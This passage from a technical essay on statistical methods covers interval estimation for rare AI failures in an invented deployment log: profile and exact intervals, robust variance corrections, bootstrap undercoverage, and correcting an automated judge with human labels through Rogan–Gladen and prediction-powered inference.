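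Over repeated logs and samples, the ordinary profile interval contains the true odds ratio about 98% of the time, Firth's about 96% and the exact interval about 99%. All three have adequate coverage, but their upper limits are too high to narrow down how large the effect could be. Switching to a different interval would not fix this, because there is only one failure outside very long conversations.

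Published simulations give conflicting results for Firth's profile intervals. In *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020), their coverage was close to or slightly above 95%, with a maximum of 97.9%. Intervals from ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, did far worse when the researchers chose the penalty strength from the data, with coverage as low as 19% in some settings.

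*Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression* (2021) studied event counts in two groups, which is closer to our example. It found poor coverage for one type of Firth profile interval and recommended ordinary profile intervals in almost all situations. An exact method was too conservative, but a version that counts only half the probability of the observed result (*mid-P*) did quite well. For a single condition, the ordinary profile interval seems the best default, and the exact interval seems better for a developer who needs guaranteed coverage.

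### Records with high leverage

Standard errors can also be too small because a few records have unusual features. In linear regression, the simplest robust variance estimator, HC0, uses each record's squared residual to estimate that record's error variance. A high-leverage record pulls the fit towards its own label, which makes its residual too small. If all errors have variance *σ*², a record with leverage *h* has an average squared residual of (1 − *h*)*σ*².

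Suppose only two labelled turns are in Icelandic, and the regression has a coefficient for that language. Each has a leverage of about ½, so HC0 gives about half the correct variance for the coefficient. There are several corrections:

- HC2 divides each squared residual by 1 − *h*. This gives the right variance on average if all errors are equally variable.
- HC3 divides by (1 − *h*)², which in this example gives about twice the right variance.
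- The *jackknife* removes each record in turn and refits the regression. The error in predicting a removed record is its ordinary residual divided by 1 − *h*, so the jackknife and HC3 give similar results.

If only one labelled turn were in Icelandic, its leverage would be 1 and its residual would be zero whatever its label. HC2 and HC3 would then divide zero by zero. *From Replications to Revelations* (2024) compares two ways to avoid this: setting that turn's error to zero or using the overall standard deviation.

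Leverage also matters when a regression has many coefficients. *Variance Estimation for Saturated Fixed-Effect Specifications* (2026) gives large-sample formulas for evenly spread leverage and equally variable errors. With one coefficient for every five records, they imply coverage of about 92% for HC0, 95% for HC2 and 97% for HC3. When errors are unequally variable, HC2 can be wrong even in large samples, according to *Inference in Linear Regression Models with Many Covariates and Heteroskedasticity* (2015), while HC3 intervals remain conservative. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) cites simulations by Long and Ervin that led them to recommend HC3.

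Stronger corrections can overshoot. For a record with a leverage of 0.9 in a large sample, HC2 multiplies the squared residual by 10, HC3 by 100 and a later variant, HC4, by 10,000. *A Beta-Based Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator* (Cunha, Cribari-Neto and Marinho, 2026) proposes a correction that adapts to the overall pattern of leverage. In a simulation of 50 observations, one had extreme leverage and some errors were about 50 times as variable as others. Tests based on ordinary standard errors rejected the true coefficient more than 30% of the time, compared with 7.5% for HC3 and 6.3% for the new method. The corresponding intervals would cover the true coefficient less than 70% of the time with ordinary standard errors, 92.5% with HC3 and 93.7% with the new method.

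None of these corrections can make up for missing failures. In a uniform sample of the invented log, each turn from a very long conversation has a leverage of about 1/20, so HC3 multiplies its squared residual by 1.11. But those turns usually include no failures, so their residuals are zero both before and after the correction. The jackknife is more informative when the sample contains a single failure outside very long conversations. Removing that turn makes the odds ratio infinite, which shows that the estimate depends on one record.

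Standard logistic regression intervals can also be inaccurate when the model has many features. In an example from *SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues, 2021) with 4,000 records and 800 features, the fitted coefficients were systematically too large. *SLOE* corrects the estimates and intervals using a fast approximation to refitting the model without each record in turn. The theory behind this correction assumes that event probabilities don't shrink towards zero, so the correction is poorly suited to very rare failures.

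To allow for repeated turns by the same user, the developer can again sum over each user's turns before squaring when computing *B*, or leave out one whole user at a time in the jackknife. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, found that jackknife methods of this kind can be much more reliable than existing methods for linear regression when there are few groups or their sizes vary a lot. If the 20 failures in very long conversations came from just two users, ten from each, the standard error of the underlying log odds ratio would be about 0.71 instead of 0.23, even with the whole log labelled.

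## When bootstrap intervals undercover

The bootstrap replaces variance formulas with computation and can be applied to almost any estimate, including weighted rates and odds ratios. But in the invented log, a 95% bootstrap interval can contain the true number of failures only about half the time.

### Building the intervals

Every version begins in the same way:

1. From the *n* labelled records, draw *n* records at random with replacement, keeping each one's label, features and weight. Some records appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
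2. Recompute the estimate from this *resample*.
3. Repeat, usually at least 1,000 times.

The versions differ in how they turn the resampled estimates into an interval:

- The *percentile* interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled estimates.
- The *normal* interval is the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the resampled estimates.
- The *studentised* interval also needs a standard error from each resample. For each one, calculate *t* = (resampled estimate − original estimate) / (standard error from the resample). The interval runs from the original estimate minus the 97.5th percentile of *t* times the original standard error, to the original estimate minus the 2.5th percentile of *t* times the original standard error.

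Lam and Liu (2023), in *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation*, also describe the *basic* interval, which flips the percentile interval around the original estimate. For a uniform sample of 20,000 turns with two failures, the four versions give:

| Version | 95% interval for the number of failures |
|---|---|
| Percentile | 0 to 2,500 |
| Basic | −500 to 2,000 |
| Normal | −386 to 2,386 |
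| Studentised | 50 to infinity |

The studentised interval has no upper limit because 13.5% of the resamples contain no failures. Those resamples have a standard error of zero, so their *t* is minus infinity. The 2.5th percentile of *t*, which sets the upper limit, is therefore also minus infinity.

Using too few resamples can also cause undercoverage. In a regression with 9,000 features, Lam and Liu found that basic and percentile intervals built from ten resamples had coverage of only about 80%. Most of this shortfall would occur even if the bootstrap worked perfectly. The true value would be equally likely to take any of the 11 positions among the ten ordered estimates, so it would fall outside their range 2 times in 11. Using more resamples fixes this problem, but not the one that matters most in a log with rare failures.

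### Why a missed record adds no uncertainty

A resample can contain only records from the original sample. If the sample has no low-risk failures, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap treats the low-risk failure rate as zero. The interval therefore doesn't account for the possibility that one more draw would have found a failure with a weight of 990.

If the sample contains *k* failures, each of the *n* draws in a resample misses all of them with probability 1 − *k*/*n*. The chance that the resample contains none is therefore

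(1 − *k*/*n*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*k*).

The chance that a bootstrap resample of a large uniform sample contains no failures is about 37% if the sample has one failure, 13.5% if it has two, 5% if it has three and 1.8% if it has four. With up to three failures, the 95% percentile interval therefore starts at zero, which seems reasonable. If the sample has no failures, every resample also has none, so the interval is the single point zero.

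A textbook example shows the same problem. Suppose we draw *n* numbers uniformly at random between 0 and an unknown limit *θ*, and estimate *θ* by the largest. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a short proof that the bootstrap fails here. In large samples, the gap between *θ* and the largest number, multiplied by *n*, follows a smooth exponential distribution. The bootstrap approximates this gap with the difference between the largest number in the sample and the largest in each resample. That difference is exactly zero in about 63% of resamples, because they include the sample's largest number. No resample can include a larger number, although *θ* is always larger.

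### Coverage in the invented log

We can calculate how often each interval would contain the true total of 1,000 failures. These calculations assume a large number of resamples, drawn separately within each stratum:

| Design | Standard error | Percentile | Normal | Studentised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 707 | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Even split | 454 | 53% | 49% | 57% |
| Neyman allocation | 378 | 81% | 81% | 88% |

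For the uniform sample, nearly all the misses come from the 13.5% of samples with no failures.

For the even split, about 82% of samples contain no low-risk failures. In those samples, the percentile interval reaches the true total of 1,000 only if there are at least 82 high-risk failures (80 are expected), which happens about 42% of the time. The intervals from the other 18% of samples almost always contain the true total. Coverage is therefore 0.82 × 0.42 + 0.18, or about 53%.

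Under Neyman allocation, about 71% of samples have no low-risk failures. Each high-risk failure has a weight of 30 instead of 10, so the interval is wider and reaches 1,000 in about 73% of those samples.

The even split gives a more precise estimate than the uniform sample but a much worse bootstrap interval, and the problem is harder to notice. When a uniform sample misses every failure, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which is clearly not credible. An even-split sample that misses the low-risk failures still contains about 80 others, so it gives a plausible-looking percentile interval of about 630 to 980.

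The bootstrap works well when the estimate depends on many records rather than a few. If the developer could take a uniform sample of a million turns, it would contain about 100 failures, all with the same weight, and the percentile interval would cover the true rate about 95% of the time.

### The odds ratio

The leverage sample has 20 failures in very long conversations and about one elsewhere. If there is one failure elsewhere, 37% of bootstrap resamples omit it, which makes their odds ratios infinite. The percentile interval runs from about 5 to infinity, which reflects the uncertainty accurately but is not very useful.

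Some software silently drops resamples that have no finite estimate. The same interval then runs from about 5 to 28. This makes the estimate look much more precise than it is, because the dropped resamples were evidence that the odds ratio might be very large.

In the 37.5% of leverage samples with no failures elsewhere, every resample gives an infinite odds ratio, so the percentile interval contains no finite values. The percentile interval therefore covers the log's true odds ratio in only about 62% of leverage samples, even if the developer keeps the infinite estimates. For the samples with no failures elsewhere, the profile-likelihood interval from the previous section still gives a useful lower limit of 9.9.

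### What simulations have found

Gao compared the leverage interval described earlier with a bootstrap. For each of 100 resamples, the bootstrap drew *N* records with replacement from the full data, took a leverage sample from them and refitted the regression. It then built a normal interval from the spread of the coefficients across the resamples. Our developer couldn't use this bootstrap, because it requires the outcome of every record in the log.

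The simulated data sets had 1,000 or 5,000 records and 10 or 50 features. The features came from a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces occasional extreme values and therefore a few high-leverage records. Gao drew new outcomes 100 times for each setting and tried leverage samples of 100 or more records. The bootstrap often did well, but its coverage sometimes fell below the stated level, notably with 10 features and 5,000 records. In tests at the 5% level, it also rejected true values more than 5% of the time, especially with 10 features.

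Using only 100 resamples can't explain much of the undercoverage, because by itself it would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to about 94.7%. A few influential records are a plausible cause, but the study did not test this. It used one table of features for each setting and did not compare tables with and without extreme records. It also simulated normally distributed errors rather than rare failures. The simulation is therefore evidence that bootstrap intervals for leverage samples can undercover, but it doesn't establish how often they do or why.

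A simulation by Wang and colleagues gives more direct evidence about rare events. They generated data sets of a million records with one normally distributed feature, and lowered the event rate from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 500,000. At the lowest rate, the data had two events, and 110 of 1,000 bootstrap resamples had no logistic regression estimate.

The formula *e*^(−2) predicts that about 135 of the resamples would contain neither event. The observed number is somewhat lower than chance would easily explain, perhaps because the fitting program sometimes stopped at a large finite value when the true solution was infinite. Either way, having a million records did not prevent the bootstrap from failing, because how often it failed depended on the number of events.

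At the same event rate, the outcome-based subsampling method by Wang and colleagues produced no estimate in 18 of 1,000 samples when it drew 200 records after a pilot of 200, and in one when it drew 1,000 records. But the method repeatedly selects the same two events, so its reliable fits don't mean we can learn much about the underlying process from two events.

### Few users with the condition

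Economists have studied a similar problem in grouped data, such as workers within states, when only a few groups receive a treatment. In a deployment log, each user's turns could form a group, and the treatment could be having very long conversations. If only a handful of users have such conversations, the number of those users matters more than the number of turns, even with twenty thousand turns.

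Many of these studies use a *wild bootstrap*, which keeps all the features and multiplies each group's residuals by a random number, such as 1 or −1, instead of resampling records. The *unrestricted* version uses residuals from the ordinary fit, while the *restricted* version uses residuals from a fit with the coefficient fixed at the value being tested.

MacKinnon and colleagues simulated bootstrap tests that should reject a true value 5% of the time. With 24 groups of very unequal size, two of them treated, the standard unrestricted version rejected it almost 28% of the time, so the matching confidence interval would cover the true value only about 72% of the time. A newer version that uses jackknife-style residuals rejected the true value over 12% of the time in its worst case.

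When few groups are treated, most methods reject far too often, but the restricted wild bootstrap usually rejects too rarely, according to work by MacKinnon and Webb cited in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022). With only one treated group, it may almost never reject. When a result seems suspiciously weak, the paper suggests trying an ordinary restricted wild bootstrap, which changes signs record by record and sometimes works surprisingly well.

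Intervals based on these tests would range from much too narrow to uselessly wide, depending on the version of the bootstrap. So if two users account for all the very long conversations, the choice of bootstrap could determine whether conversation length appears to matter.

### Heavy tails

The bootstrap can fail for an average when extreme values are common enough to make the variance infinite. *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Athreya, 1987) proves this for averages that, after rescaling, approach a fixed distribution as the sample grows. The bootstrap version approaches a random distribution instead, so two researchers with equally huge samples could get quite different estimates of the uncertainty because their samples contain different extreme values.

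*Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Hall, 1990) showed that when the bootstrap fails to converge in this way, a few extreme values determine its behaviour. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proved that even a weak version of the bootstrap's usual guarantee requires finite variance to hold with certainty in large samples. A slightly weaker condition is enough for it to hold with probability approaching one.

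These theorems don't strictly apply to the invented log. Each record contributes either zero or its weight, and the largest weight in the even split is 990, so the variance is finite and the bootstrap would work with enough labels.

But a log with rare failures behaves similarly at the sample sizes developers can label. Suppose the number of labels grows while failures become rarer, so that a uniform sample still contains two failures on average. The actual count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The bootstrap count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the number of failures in the sample, which might be zero, one or five. That mean varies from sample to sample no matter how many harmless turns the developer labels, so the bootstrap does not converge to the correct distribution.

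Lam and Liu bound the bootstrap's coverage error without relying on large-sample limits. The bound is small if the original estimate and the resampled estimates both approximately follow the same normal distribution. In the even split, about 82% of estimates are near 800 and most of the others are near 1,790. About 78% of estimates are below 940, compared with about 45% under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. With a gap that large, the bound allows coverage errors of more than 60 percentage points, so it gives no useful guarantee.

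### When the bootstrap is too wide

The bootstrap doesn't always undercover. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2015) studied linear regressions in which the number of features was a substantial fraction of the number of records. It compared the *pairs bootstrap*, which resamples whole records as in the steps above, with the *residual bootstrap*, which keeps the features fixed and resamples only the errors.

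When the features were normally distributed and there were three for every ten records, the pairs bootstrap overestimated the variance of a least-squares coefficient by a factor of about 1.3. With one feature for every two records, its 95% intervals were about 80% too wide and almost never missed the true value. This happens because a typical resample contains only about 63% of the records, so it has fewer distinct records per feature than the original data. If there are more than about 63 features for every 100 records, most resamples have too few distinct records for a unique fit.

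The residual bootstrap, by contrast, gave intervals that were too narrow. Its 95% intervals missed the true value 10–15% of the time with three features for every ten records, and about 20% of the time with one feature for every two records. A regression with many features fits some of the noise, so its residuals are smaller than the true errors.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also warn that the ordinary bootstrap gives invalid intervals for logistic regression when there are many features relative to records. This could affect a regression on a long embedding, but a regression on conversation length and a few other conditions, with 20,000 labels, has far too few features for the problem to arise.

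El Karoui and Purdom's theory also assumes that all records come from the same distribution, which limits how influential any one record can be. Their results therefore don't contradict the undercoverage in the invented log, where a single low-risk failure outweighs dozens of high-risk ones.

Bootstrap intervals can also be too wide when the developer has labelled an entire group. In the leverage design that labels all 10,000 turns from very long conversations, that group is known to contain 20 failures, yet resampling makes the count vary from about 12 to 29. An interval for the underlying odds ratio should include that variation, but an interval for the odds ratio in this log should keep the fully labelled group fixed and resample only the others.

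### Pinterest's use of the bootstrap

Dobi and colleagues bootstrap each day's sample at Pinterest to get intervals that they describe as robust to heavy-tailed weights. Their paper doesn't test this claim. They report the bias and spread of the estimates in simulations, but not how often a bootstrap interval contains the true rate.

The bootstrap probably works well enough for the policy areas Pinterest describes. The system can detect weekly changes as small as 5% to 6.5%, which implies daily intervals of about ±7–9% of the rate. An equally weighted sample would need roughly 500 to 900 violations for that precision, so no single violation is likely to dominate the estimate. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a sample that missed an important kind of violation would make the interval look too narrow. Pinterest partly guards against this by checking the detectable changes against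 past fluctuations.

With heavier tails, the claim of robustness looks doubtful. The score distributions in the simulation imply that, without a sampling floor, the estimation weights would have infinite variance whenever the exponent *γ* on the risk score is 1.5 or more. The floor of 0.000001 keeps the variance finite but still allows very large weights. At Pinterest's usual setting of *γ* = 1, the variance is finite even without the floor. At *γ* = 4, a few extreme weights dominate every estimate, which is close to the situation in which Athreya proved that the bootstrap fails.

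The bootstrap could help at *γ* = 4 by showing that an estimate depends on one or two sampled items, but it would not detect equally influential items that the day's sample missed. Robustness to heavy-tailed weights therefore seems the wrong reason to use the bootstrap, although the bootstrap is a reasonable check on the variance formula when weights are moderate and there are many violations.

### Repairs

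Statisticians have proposed many changes to the bootstrap. The hardest test for them is the usual even-split sample, with 80 high-risk failures and no low-risk ones. The true total is 1,000:

| Method | Upper limit on failures |
|---|---|
| Percentile, resampling within strata | 980 |
| Resamples one-tenth the usual size | 960 |
| Wild bootstrap | 975 |
| Studentised | 990 |
| Cheap bootstrap, ten resamples | about 990 |
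| Model that allows for unseen failures | about 3,300 |
| Exact stratum limits | 4,810 |

Resampling within strata is the right way to bootstrap a stratified sample because it keeps the number of labels in each stratum fixed, as the original design did. It matters when strata differ in size or failure rate, but it makes almost no difference here because the low-risk stratum has no failures to resample.

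**Smaller resamples** fix the bootstrap's failure in the textbook example of the largest number. The *m-out-of-n bootstrap* draws only *m* of the *n* records each time, then scales the variation down to match the full sample. If *m* is a small fraction of *n*, most resamples omit the largest number, so the gap between the resample's largest number and the full sample's is rarely zero. *Asymptotic Theory for M-Estimates in Unstable AR(p) Processes with Infinite Variance Innovations* (2015) tested the method on simulated time series with infinite-variance errors. Over 10,000 series for each setting, its 95% intervals contained the true value very close to 95% of the time.

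Using resamples smaller than the original sample can worsen coverage when failures are rare. Suppose a uniform sample of 20,000 turns contains one failure, giving an estimate of 500 failures in the full log, and the developer draws resamples of 2,000 turns. About 90% of the resamples contain no failures, so their estimates are zero, 500 below the original. The developer multiplies this shortfall by √(2,000/20,000), or 0.32, to adjust for the smaller resample size. This gives an upper limit of about 660, compared with 1,500 for the ordinary percentile interval. Over all uniform samples, coverage falls from 86% to about 59%.

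Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) also note that repairs based on smaller samples can give much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap when the variance is infinite. In *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, they study a wild bootstrap as an alternative.

**The wild bootstrap** is most useful for regressions with unequal error variances. *From Replications to Revelations* found that its tests rejected true null hypotheses less often than tests based on HC2 standard errors, but more often than tests based on HC3. When data are grouped by user, the method randomly multiplies each user's residuals by +1 or −1, so ten users allow only 1,024 combinations. For so few groups, *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends a scheme by Webb that gives each group six possible multipliers instead of two.

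The wild bootstrap randomly changes the signs of residuals. This has no effect in a stratum with no failures, because every label and fitted rate there is zero, so every residual is zero too. Even with one failure in a uniform sample, nearly every resampled estimate is close to either 0 or 1,000, so the interval can't extend far beyond 1,000.

A sample with fewer failures also gives a smaller standard error, and **studentising** adjusts for this. It raises coverage under Neyman allocation from 81% to 88%, because its intervals extend further upward. But about 72% of uniform samples get an infinite upper limit, and those with no failures get no interval. The method also depends on the standard error formula, and Wang and colleagues found that their formula for logistic regression underestimated the variance when events were rare.

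**The cheap bootstrap** needs very few resamples. It multiplies the typical distance between the resampled estimates and the original one by a *t* critical value, which is larger when there are fewer resamples. Lam and Liu show that a single resample can be enough if the estimates are close to normal, but the interval is then about five times as wide on average as it would be with many resamples. With ten resamples, it is about 11% wider.

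In the even split, that extra width raises coverage to about 85% with one resample, by a rough calculation. But the interval is wide because one resample is a poor guide to the high-risk variation, and the method still doesn't allow for unseen low-risk failures. The width also varies greatly. If a uniform sample contains two failures, there is a 27% chance that the resample also contains exactly two, which gives an interval of zero width.

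*Orthogonal Bootstrap* (Liu, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) also reduces the number of resamples. It calculates most of the variation with a formula and uses resampling only for the rest, which avoids the extra width of the cheap bootstrap's intervals. It approximates the standard bootstrap with unlimited resamples, so it would have the same undercoverage.

Modelling the tail of the distribution can allow for records that the sample missed. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) resamples from a partly modelled distribution instead of the raw sample. A fitted tail can generate values larger than any in the sample, which the ordinary bootstrap can't do.

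For failure labels, the developer could draw each stratum's failure rate from the beta distribution behind the Jeffreys interval instead of resampling records. For a stratum with no failures, this distribution behaves as if the sample had contained half a failure. The developer then multiplies each rate by the stratum's size and adds the results, repeats the process many times, and takes percentiles of the totals. In the invented log, this would raise the coverage of the even split from 53% to about 97%.

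The improvement comes from an assumption about unobserved failures. A different assumption would give a different upper limit, and we couldn't tell from the data which was right. The exact stratum limits are wider but don't need such an assumption, so they seem better for a safety claim.

More labels would also help, but reducing the chance of finding no low-risk failures to 5% would require about 148,500 low-risk labels, more than seven times the developer's whole labeling budget.

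## Correcting an automated judge with human labels

A judge could label every turn in the invented log, but its verdicts can't simply replace human labels, because most of the turns it flags may be harmless.

Suppose the judge again flags 0.1% of harmless turns (its *false-positive rate*) but catches only 900 of the 1,000 failures (a *sensitivity* of 90%). It flags 10,899 turns in all, about 10,000 of them harmless. The measured failure rate is about eleven times too high, and only one in twelve flagged turns is a real failure. Both figures would be nearly the same if the judge caught all 1,000 failures.

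The same judge would cause little error if failures were more common. In Pinterest's simulation, where 0.5% of items broke the rules, it would overstate the rate by about 10%.

A judge can also be better at tracking changes in the failure rate than at measuring the rate itself. If failures doubled to 2,000, the number of flags would rise from 10,899 to about 11,800, and chance alone would rarely cause an increase that large. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.100% to 0.109% would produce the same increase, and a new style of harmless conversation could easily cause such a rise.

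### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, they can undo their effect. Write *r* for the true failure rate, *s* for the sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *j* for the share of turns the judge flags. Flags come from real failures and from harmless turns, so

*j* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*j* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

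Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges. In the invented log, the correction gives (0.0010899 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 0.0001, the true rate.

The estimate is fragile because it depends on subtracting two nearly equal numbers. If the developer thought the false-positive rate *f* was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would be about 2,110 failures. If they thought it was 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. Errors in the sensitivity *s* matter much less, and using 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to about 1,125. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves for a related estimator that a small error in *s* matters *r*/(1 − *r*) times as much as an equal error in *f*. At a failure rate of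 1 in 10,000, an error in *f* therefore matters about 10,000 times as much as an equal error in *s*.

In practice, the developer has to estimate *s* and *f* by having people check some turns. A small error in *j* changes the estimate by 1/(*s* − *f*) times that error. For *f* the multiplier is −(1 − *r*)/(*s* − *f*), and for *s* it is −*r*/(*s* − *f*). Squaring each multiplier, multiplying by the variance of that input and adding up gives

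variance of the estimate ≈ [*j*(1 − *j*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*h* + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*k*] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where the judge reads *n* turns, and people check *h* harmless turns and *k* failures. If the judge reads the whole log and the developer asks only about that log, the first term disappears. The last term is small. With 100 checked failures, it contributes a standard error of only about 33 failures. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the middle term:

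| Harmless turns checked by people | False positives among them | Standard error (truth: 1,000 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 11,000 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 250,000 | 250 | 690 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 330 |

Spending the whole budget on checking the judge gives a standard error of 2,500 failures, compared with 707 for a uniform sample of 20,000 human labels and no judge. The corrected judge would need about 250,000 checks to match that. Even a judge that made no mistakes on 20,000 harmless turns could, by the rule of three, have a false-positive rate of up to 1.5 in 10,000, and so could flag more harmless turns than there are failures.

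Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of random human labels. On our log, a judge with 90% sensitivity would meet their condition only if its false-positive rate were below about 1 in 14,000. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

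They also give a rule for dividing human checks between the two kinds of record. For our judge, the rule works out to about 90 harmless turns for every failure, while the variance formula itself gives about 1,050. The ratios differ because the rule assumes that the share flagged is close to the true rate, and here the two are a factor of eleven apart. With either ratio, nearly all the checks go to harmless turns, so the standard error is almost the same.

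Their confidence interval adds one imaginary success and one imaginary error to each set of checks. This helps when samples are small, but the imaginary false positive matters when failures are rare. After 20,000 checks of harmless turns, it still lowers the estimate by about 550 failures. If people also checked 100 known failures, the 95% interval would run from 0 to about 5,500 failures.

Shen and colleagues try to steady the estimate by restricting *s* and *f* to ranges that the human labels make plausible. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped records by the judge's confidence. The restriction would probably help less here, because the plausible range for *f* after 20,000 random checks would correspond to almost 6,000 failures.

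### Weighted samples and the judge's errors

A judge can also label a weighted sample, as at Pinterest. In our even split, the judge would wrongly flag about ten turns in each group. High-risk turns have a weight of 10 and low-risk turns a weight of 990, so one false positive in the low-risk group counts as much as 99 real failures in the high-risk group. The high-risk mistakes would add about 100 failures to the estimate, and the low-risk mistakes would add about 9,900.

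Pinterest's expert checks after an alert should catch mistakes like these. But checking only flagged items removes false positives without adding back the failures the judge missed. If experts corrected every flag in our example, the estimate would average 900 instead of 1,000.

The developer also needs to measure the judge's error rates on a sample drawn by the same design, using the same weights. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless high-risk turns but only 0.08% of the rest, which averages 0.1% over the log. High-risk turns make up half of the even-split sample, so the unweighted false-positive rate is about 1%. With that rate, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of about −105,000 failures. Weighting each checked turn gives the correct 0.1% on average, but that estimate depends mostly on about eight false flags among low-risk turns.

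A ready-made test set can mislead in the same way, because its harmless examples may be harder or easier to judge than those in the log. A difference of 1 in 10,000 in the false-positive rate would more than double the estimate.

### Adding up the judge's errors directly

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating *s* and *f*. The judge scores every record, people label a sample, and the developer uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error. When the developer deliberately labels some records more often than others, the method is called *active inference*. Write *g* for the judge's prediction, which can be a yes-or-no verdict or a probability, *y* for the human label and *π* for the record's inclusion probability. Then

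estimated rate = (1/*N*) × [sum of *g* over the log + sum of (*y* − *g*)/*π* over the labelled records].

Like the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, the second sum is unbiased, so its expected value is the total of *y* − *g* over the whole log. Adding the total of *g* gives the total of *y*, which is the true number of failures. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any judge, even one whose predictions are random. It requires only that the inclusion probabilities be known and nonzero, and that the developer fix each prediction before seeing that record's label.

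Lee and colleagues show that unweighted prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more or less common in the human-labelled set than in the records being measured. Weighting prevents this bias when the labelled set is sampled from the log itself. The Rogan–Gladen estimator stays unbiased despite the difference in failure rates, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

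A bad judge makes the estimate less precise instead of biasing it. If records enter the sample independently, the variance is

(1/*N*²) × sum of (*y* − *g*)² × (1/*π* − 1) over the log.

Raising one record's *π* slightly lowers this in proportion to (*y* − *g*)²/*π*². The developer doesn't know *y* in advance, but can use *e*², the average squared error for records that look alike. With a fixed number of labels, the best design makes *e*²/*π*² the same for every record, so

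*π* should be proportional to *e*.

If the judge gives an accurate probability *q*, then *e* is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). For rare failures, this is the square-root rule again.

In the invented log, 8.3% of flagged turns are failures, compared with about 1 in 100,000 of the others. The rule samples flagged turns at 87 times the rate of the others, so humans label about 1,730 flagged turns and 18,270 others. The table compares this split with other ways to use 20,000 human labels. In every row except the first, the judge also runs on the whole log.

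| Method | Standard error, in failures |
|---|---|
| Human labels only, drawn uniformly | 707 |
| Rogan–Gladen, uniform labels | 2,500 |
| Prediction-powered, uniform labels, each flag counts as 1 | 2,250 |
| Prediction-powered, uniform labels, each flag counts as 0.083 | 680 |
| Active, each flag counts as 0.083 | 243 |

Counting each flag as 1 is worse than ignoring the judge, because the developer must then estimate the number of false alarms, 10,000, from a sample that contains about 20 of them. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that with yes-or-no verdicts the best correction multiplies each flag by a suitable factor. Here that factor is about 0.083, the share of flags that are real. In their simulations, scaling made intervals about 35–55% narrower than counting each flag as 1. When the judge was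 right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the scaled ones.

With uniform labels, even the best scaling reduces our standard error only from 707 to 680. Nearly all of the benefit comes from using the judge's verdicts to choose the turns that people read.

### When the judge is confidently wrong

Under the active design, about 83% of samples still contain none of the 100 failures that the judge missed, so the estimate is usually around 900 and its standard error is far too small. By a rough calculation, a 95% normal interval would contain the true total only about 73% of the time. Exact limits for the flagged and unflagged turns, combined as before, give a typical interval of about 760 to 3,200. That is narrower than the 530 to 3,630 from Neyman allocation with the risk score, but even with the judge, it is necessary to search among turns that look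 harmless.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in real data. Its method labels one record at a time. Each step samples from all the unlabelled records, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions, and then updates the predictor. Each step also produces an estimate from the labels so far, the predictions for the remaining records and the weighted prediction error on the newest record. The final estimate is the average of these estimates.

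They tested it on eight datasets. One contained 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, or about 1 in 640. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the 95% intervals had this coverage over 1,000 runs:

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Pro-Active Inference | 64.6% |
| Sequential active inference | 82.0% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | 63.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference, uniform labels | 92.1% |
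| Uniform labels, no predictions | 92.1% |

The three methods with the worst coverage all used predictions to choose which transactions to label. Wu and colleagues suggest that missed frauds made both the estimates and their standard errors too small. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so these methods may rarely have sampled some of them.

The sampling rule may have contributed. Wu and colleagues measured uncertainty as twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the predicted chance of fraud. For small *p*, this is proportional to *p*, while the best rule is proportional to the square root of *p*, so their measure gives apparently safe records less weight than the best rule would. They mixed uncertainty-based sampling half and half with uniform sampling, which gave every transaction at least a roughly 1.25% chance of selection.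 If all 39 unexpected frauds had been near that minimum, about 60% of samples would have contained none of them.

Coverage was close to 95% on the other seven datasets, which included incomes, malware and language-model test scores. Pro-Active Inference, which chooses labels adaptively, was more precise than sequential active inference at every budget on five datasets, but on two of the seven it did worse than uniform sampling without predictions.

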